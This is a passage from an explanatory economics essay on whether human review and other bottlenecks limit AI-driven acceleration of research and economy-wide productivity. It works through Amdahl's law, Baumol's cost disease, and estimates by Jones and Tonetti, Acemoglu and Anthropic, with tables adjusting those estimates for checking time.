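| 6 times (Mythos 5) | 1.82 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| 12 times (October) | 2.29 | 1.54 | 1.78 |

This formula would predict less than a doubling of progress even if every employee produced 12 times as much and there were no human bottleneck beyond what people already counted in their estimates. METR's 1.9 is slightly above the highest figure in the table and well above the first two rows, which cover more of the year METR measured. Labour may therefore matter more than the formula assumes, or AI may be improving the choice of experiments as well as their number. The benchmark index may also overstate the acceleration. If labour and computing power had to be used in fixed proportions, the staff's gains would have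 produced no acceleration, so METR's result is evidence against a strict limit from computing power at today's level.

OpenAI's experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but coding agents became more widely used and more computing power became available over the same period, so the figures can't show how much computing power matters. Supervising agents also takes computing power. Irtafax reports that monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work can use about 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

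Research also gets harder as the field advances. If research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving steadily, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the 1.59-fold gain in the table's first row is worth about five months of that growth, and the 2.29-fold gain in the last row about nine. A one-time gain from AI would therefore speed up progress only temporarily. METR did not see strong diminishing returns, but one year of data is too short to rule out a later slowdown.

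The evidence for a human bottleneck comes mostly from descriptions by people at the companies. Anthropic links its new bottleneck in human code review to Amdahl's law. OpenAI's long tasks still need interventions, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues left to work alone did not produce acceptable papers. Waiting for reviewers would also help explain why company-wide progress is smaller than individual gains, since people's estimates of their own output include the time they spend checking but not the time their work waits for a colleague.

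But the eightfold rise is in merged code, so review did not stop the code from getting through, although the company may have reviewed each change less closely. If people's unchanged steps were the only limit and had already capped the speedup at about twofold, half of the original work would still take as long as before. That is hard to reconcile with an index in which AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, unless AI saves very little time when people direct it closely. METR concluded, with low confidence, that no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's account of the finding does not mention review or human judgement as a possible obstacle.

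The human share of the work probably accounts for part of the difference between code output and progress, but that part could be small and still fit these figures. Measuring it would require data on the hours researchers spend on specification and review for each finished result, which none of the published figures include.

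## How does the limit enter estimates of economy-wide output?

An economy consists of millions of workflows, and AI speeds up only some of the activities in them. To estimate AI's effect on gross domestic product (GDP), an economy's annual output, economists need to know how large those activities are and how much faster they get, as in Amdahl's formula. They must also judge how much the rest of the economy limits the gains. Published estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to economic growth of nearly 10% in 2040.

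### Hulten's theorem

Under Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by roughly the size of the gain times the activity's share of output. If an activity accounts for 20% of output and becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by about 0.2%. For a very small improvement, σ (the elasticity of substitution) makes no difference.

AI's effect on a single task is often large, so forecasters have to extend the theorem to large changes, and each way of doing so implies an assumption about σ. The table compares three rules for an activity with a 20% share. The first multiplies the share by the fraction of time saved. The second, Amdahl's formula, assumes fixed proportions and lets the freed time move to the rest of the work. The third, in the last column, assumes σ = 1.

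| Speed of the activity | Share × time saved | Amdahl's formula | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% faster | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 times | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 10 times | 18% | 22% | 58% |
| 100 times | 20% | 25% | 151% |
| No time at all | 20% | 25% | no limit |

The first rule gives a smaller gain than Amdahl's law because it measures only how much cheaper the original output becomes, while someone who saves 20% of their time can use it to produce 25% more. At σ = 1, people keep spending a fifth of their budget on the activity however cheap it gets. As in a single workflow, the choice of rule makes little difference when speed doubles, but it changes the estimated gain sixfold when speed increases a hundredfold.

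### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often end up with a smaller share of GDP, while services that improve slowly end up with a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it follows from the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

Suppose people spend half their working time making goods and half caring for one another, and then learn to make goods ten times faster. If they still want the two in the same proportions, the old amount of goods takes 5% of the old total time and the care still takes 50%. Care rises from half of the work to 91% of it, even though the same care takes no longer than before. Care also becomes more expensive relative to goods. If an hour's work earns the same in both, an hour of care now costs as much as ten times the goods it did before.

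This first tenfold improvement raises output 1.82 times. A second one would add only 9%, because making goods is now a small part of the work. By Hulten's theorem, a 1% gain in making goods was worth 0.5% of output at the start and is worth 0.09% after the first improvement. If σ is below 1, an estimate that applies today's shares to decades of rapid improvement will therefore be too high.

### Growth when people's share of the tasks shrinks

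The slow sector in Baumol's model stays slow, but machines also take over new tasks over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines the two ideas. In its model, output requires many different tasks and σ is below 1, so the economy can't do without any large group of them. Each round of automation spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on the ones that remain. Once half of the tasks people did at the start are automated, each remaining task has twice as many workers.

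If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and there are enough machines, output per worker is one divided by the share of tasks that people still do. This is Amdahl's ceiling with a human share that falls each year, so growth depends on how quickly that share falls. The table compares machines taking over 2% of the remaining tasks each year with machines taking over 2% of the original tasks each year.

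| Share of tasks people still do | Growth if 2% of the remaining tasks go | Growth if 2% of the original list goes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 25% |
| 4% | 2% | 100% |

The first pattern gives steady growth forever, even though people end up doing almost nothing. In the second, growth explodes as the last tasks disappear. A higher σ speeds up both, and at σ = 0.5 the steady rate would be 4% instead of 2%. Aghion and colleagues use the steady pattern to explain how two centuries of automation could coexist with stable growth. In their example, workers still earn about two-thirds of national income at the end, because the few tasks left to them are essential and cost far more than what machines produce.

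Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". He notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the dangers sooner, since someone misusing AI could do great harm by damaging just one essential link, such as the financial system.

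### Putting numbers on the weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to American data. They begin with extreme cases in which machines become infinitely productive at part of the economy's work. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If machines became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3.

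Both figures assume that none of the displaced workers do anything else, so they reflect the lower of the two ceilings that apply when σ is above 0, the one for time that cannot move to other work. If the displaced workers instead joined those doing the other half of paid work and were equally good at it, the number of people doing that work would double and output would rise by about 48%. A lawyer can't become a nurse or an electrician in a month, so the lower figure is closer to the short-run effect and the higher one to what an economy might reach after years of retraining.

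Their historical estimates support the idea that growth comes from shrinking the part of the work that people do. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (TFP, output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the other tasks would have held output back. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the estimated loss is at least 57%.

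The weakest part of the exercise is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time, a step they call "heroic". Their central estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that gap falls to 0.1 points.

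They then simulate two future scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

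Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come much sooner than Jones allows for. He quotes 13% growth in 2040 for Jones's fastest scenario, so the published figures have varied between versions. Jones and Tonetti warn in their draft that its numbers may change.

For each scenario, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth on the path with a permanent 3% slows until it matches the rate at which people themselves improve, which they set at 0.5% a year.

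In these simulations, a task passes completely from people to machines, with nobody left to review the result. If every automated task kept even a few per cent of its old labour as review, the economy would be on the path that slows down, whatever the machines could do. The model also cannot add checking as a new task, because its list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti explain that they fixed the list because adding a task could easily reduce output when every task is essential. Reviewing AI's work may be such a task for the whole economy, just as AI drafts can add new review to a single job.

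### Does Acemoglu's estimate count checking?

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the first rule in the table at the start of this section, multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He puts the share at about 4.6% over ten years and estimates that TFP will rise by between 0.53% and 0.66% over the whole decade. The higher figure implies an average saving of about 14%. The lower one allows for smaller gains on tasks that AI finds harder to learn.

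His estimates of savings come from experiments that measured how much people got done with and without AI. They therefore already include the time participants spent reading and correcting the AI's drafts, but not the time a manager, client or later colleague would spend checking the work. Because the estimated savings are small, counting that extra time would change them little in absolute terms, but it could eliminate the gain.

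Other economists dispute Acemoglu's inputs more than his method. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices and got an increase of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. His inputs also come from the first generation of chatbots. His assumption that AI will affect less than 5% of tasks by the mid-2030s looks low now that agents write most of the code at some companies, although software is a small part of the economy.

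### Adding review to Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, is based on 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken a professional about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by how much time each occupation spends on such tasks and by the occupation's total earnings. If the whole economy adopted today's models over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its growth rate since 2019. Total factor productivity would grow by about 1.1% a year.

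Anthropic says it could not count work outside the chat, including the time people spend checking Claude's output. Its method uses the σ = 1 rule, so the gain on each task is the logarithm of the old time divided by the new time. The estimated gain of 1.8% a year adds up to 0.18 over the decade. An 80% time saving makes tasks five times faster, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the affected tasks must make up about 11% of all paid work (0.18 / 1.61). To show the effect of checking time, the table keeps that 11% and adds checking to the 18 minutes that the average task takes with Claude.

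| Extra checking per 90-minute task | Total time with AI | Time saved | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes | 80% | 1.8% |
| 9 minutes | 27 minutes | 70% | 1.3% |
| 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 60% | 1.0% |
| 24 minutes | 42 minutes | 53% | 0.85% |
| 36 minutes | 54 minutes | 40% | 0.6% |
| 72 minutes | 90 minutes | 0% | 0% |

The 24-minute row uses the ratio from OpenAI's GDPval study, in which experts took 27% as long to assess a piece of work as to produce it by hand. At that rate, checking halves Anthropic's estimate. The true reduction may be smaller, because people also check work done without AI, so the original task time may already include some checking. It may be larger, because someone who asks Claude for a quick draft may then spend an hour editing it.

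The estimate also depends on σ. In METR's calculation with the same 80% and 11%, fixed proportions cut the gain to just under 10% over the decade, or about 0.9% a year. Adding 24 minutes of checking lowers it to about 0.6% a year. Anthropic acknowledges that bottlenecks are possible. For example, AI may help a home inspector write reports, but the inspector still has to travel to every house.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic roughly halved its estimate of AI's productivity gains after measuring how often Claude fails. When software sent requests to Claude directly, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of tasks over five hours. Claude did much better in ordinary conversations, where people can correct it as they go. Anthropic estimates that Claude's success rate there would stay above 50% until tasks reached about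 19 hours.

Failures and checking compound each other. Suppose the person spends 18 minutes with Claude and 24 checking, and four times in ten has to throw the result away and do the task by hand. The average time is 78 minutes instead of 90, and the extra growth is only 0.16% a year. This case is pessimistic, since a failed draft is often partly usable and the 60% success rate comes from requests without a person in the conversation. Anthropic's revision can't simply be added to the table, because some of the people who spent time checking would have been repairing the same failures.

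The 80% also rests on Claude's guesses. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, and they tracked the real durations almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Randomised trials, which measure all the time people take, have usually found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one found that people took longer with AI. If the savings on the affected tasks were 26%, the extra growth would be about 0.3% a year. Most of those trials used older models, so 26% is probably too low for 2026, but the range shows that the estimate depends heavily on how much of people's time is counted.

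### What firms reported in 2026

Early evidence from firms is closer to the low estimates. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and published the results in early 2026. About 70% of the firms used AI. More than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year.

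The surveyed executives' forecast is far below Anthropic's original 1.8% and close to the reworked figures. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because Anthropic's number describes an economy in which everyone already uses AI for every task it can help with, while the survey covers firms that are still adopting it. The executives' forecasts are also guesses, and small gains are hard to see in a firm's accounts.

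In the survey, executives who used AI did so for only about an hour and a half a week on average. If AI made that work five times faster, an 80% time saving, they would finish what used to take seven and a half hours and save six hours a week, or 15% of a 40-hour week. With a 26% saving, they would gain about half an hour, or a little over 1%, which a firm could easily miss. Slow adoption alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of visible gains unless the savings on each task are well below 80%, or people spend the saved time on things that don't raise output. Human checking is one reason the savings might be lower, but the survey did not measure it.

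### New products and reorganised work

All of these estimates are based on how much cheaper AI makes existing tasks. Acemoglu states that his result holds as long as AI's effects come from cost savings and productivity improvements on individual tasks. A new drug or a new kind of service does not make an existing task cheaper, and its value has little to do with any time saved.

Jones and Tonetti account for some inventions by treating them as better ways of doing existing tasks. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach suits tractors, but it is less obvious what old task a computer game or a vaccine against a previously untreatable disease replaces. They considered a version with new products but left it out because it complicated the model and gave many of the same predictions. If new products can replace old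 ones that depend heavily on human work, the limit is looser than their model implies.

The estimate also leaves out reorganisation. Anthropic points out that the largest gains from electricity and computing came after firms rearranged production around them, and that its method can't predict how firms will do the same with AI. The software company that doubled its pull requests did so partly by changing what people reviewed. A bound calculated from existing tasks applies only while people keep organising the work the same way.

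Higher output could also pay for more of the scarce inputs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a richer economy buys more computing power and collects more data, which may relieve shortages that held back AI research. This helps little with human review, because training an experienced reviewer takes years.

### Delays that are not human labour

Some steps take a long time even when people spend little time on them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives the examples of laboratory experiments, clinical trials, installing hardware, shipping goods and getting a regulator's approval. Its formula for human effort leaves these steps out, and Liang treats them as a limit in addition to the human one. Even a perfect drug that an AI designed in seconds would need years of trials.

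Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, three for research and seven for trials and approval. If AI makes the research instant, the drug arrives in seven years, a speedup of 1.43. Hiring more reviewers would not help much, because most of the seven years is spent waiting to see how patients fare. The gap between the hours people work and the time that passes is larger here than in software projects.

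A fixed delay holds back an economy differently from a human share of the work. If AI doubles the number of good drug candidates and firms run all the trials at once, twice as many drugs reach patients each year, starting seven years later. The number of drugs per year is then limited by the patients, hospitals and money available for trials, which an economy can expand. If AI also raised the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, the number of approved drugs would double again without more trials or shorter ones.

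The delay becomes a lasting limit on growth when each advance has to wait for the one before. If engineers need to build and run one generation of power plants before they can design the next, and building and running each generation takes eight years, faster design can't shorten the cycle below eight years. A research project with five successive rounds of experiments has the same problem over a shorter period. It is hard to say how much of economic progress works like this, and none of the estimates above measure it.

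Construction, restaurants, retail and hands-on health care add almost nothing to Anthropic's 1.8% estimate, mainly because few of their tasks appear in the Claude conversations it analyzed. This is partly a gap in the evidence, since people may use other AI tools in those jobs. But Baumol's arithmetic suggests that spending will shift towards these industries as office work gets cheaper, so their slow progress would hold back total growth more each year.

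Laws and politics can also keep people in jobs that machines could do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability", the point at which AI could match human researchers at the same cost, from actual automation, which slow adoption or regulation may delay. They also expect political and regulatory limits to slow the use of AI in the wider economy even if AI research accelerates by itself. Such limits can change quickly: a government could remove a human step in a day by accepting automated inspections in place of signed ones, while a shortage of trained inspectors could take a decade to fix.
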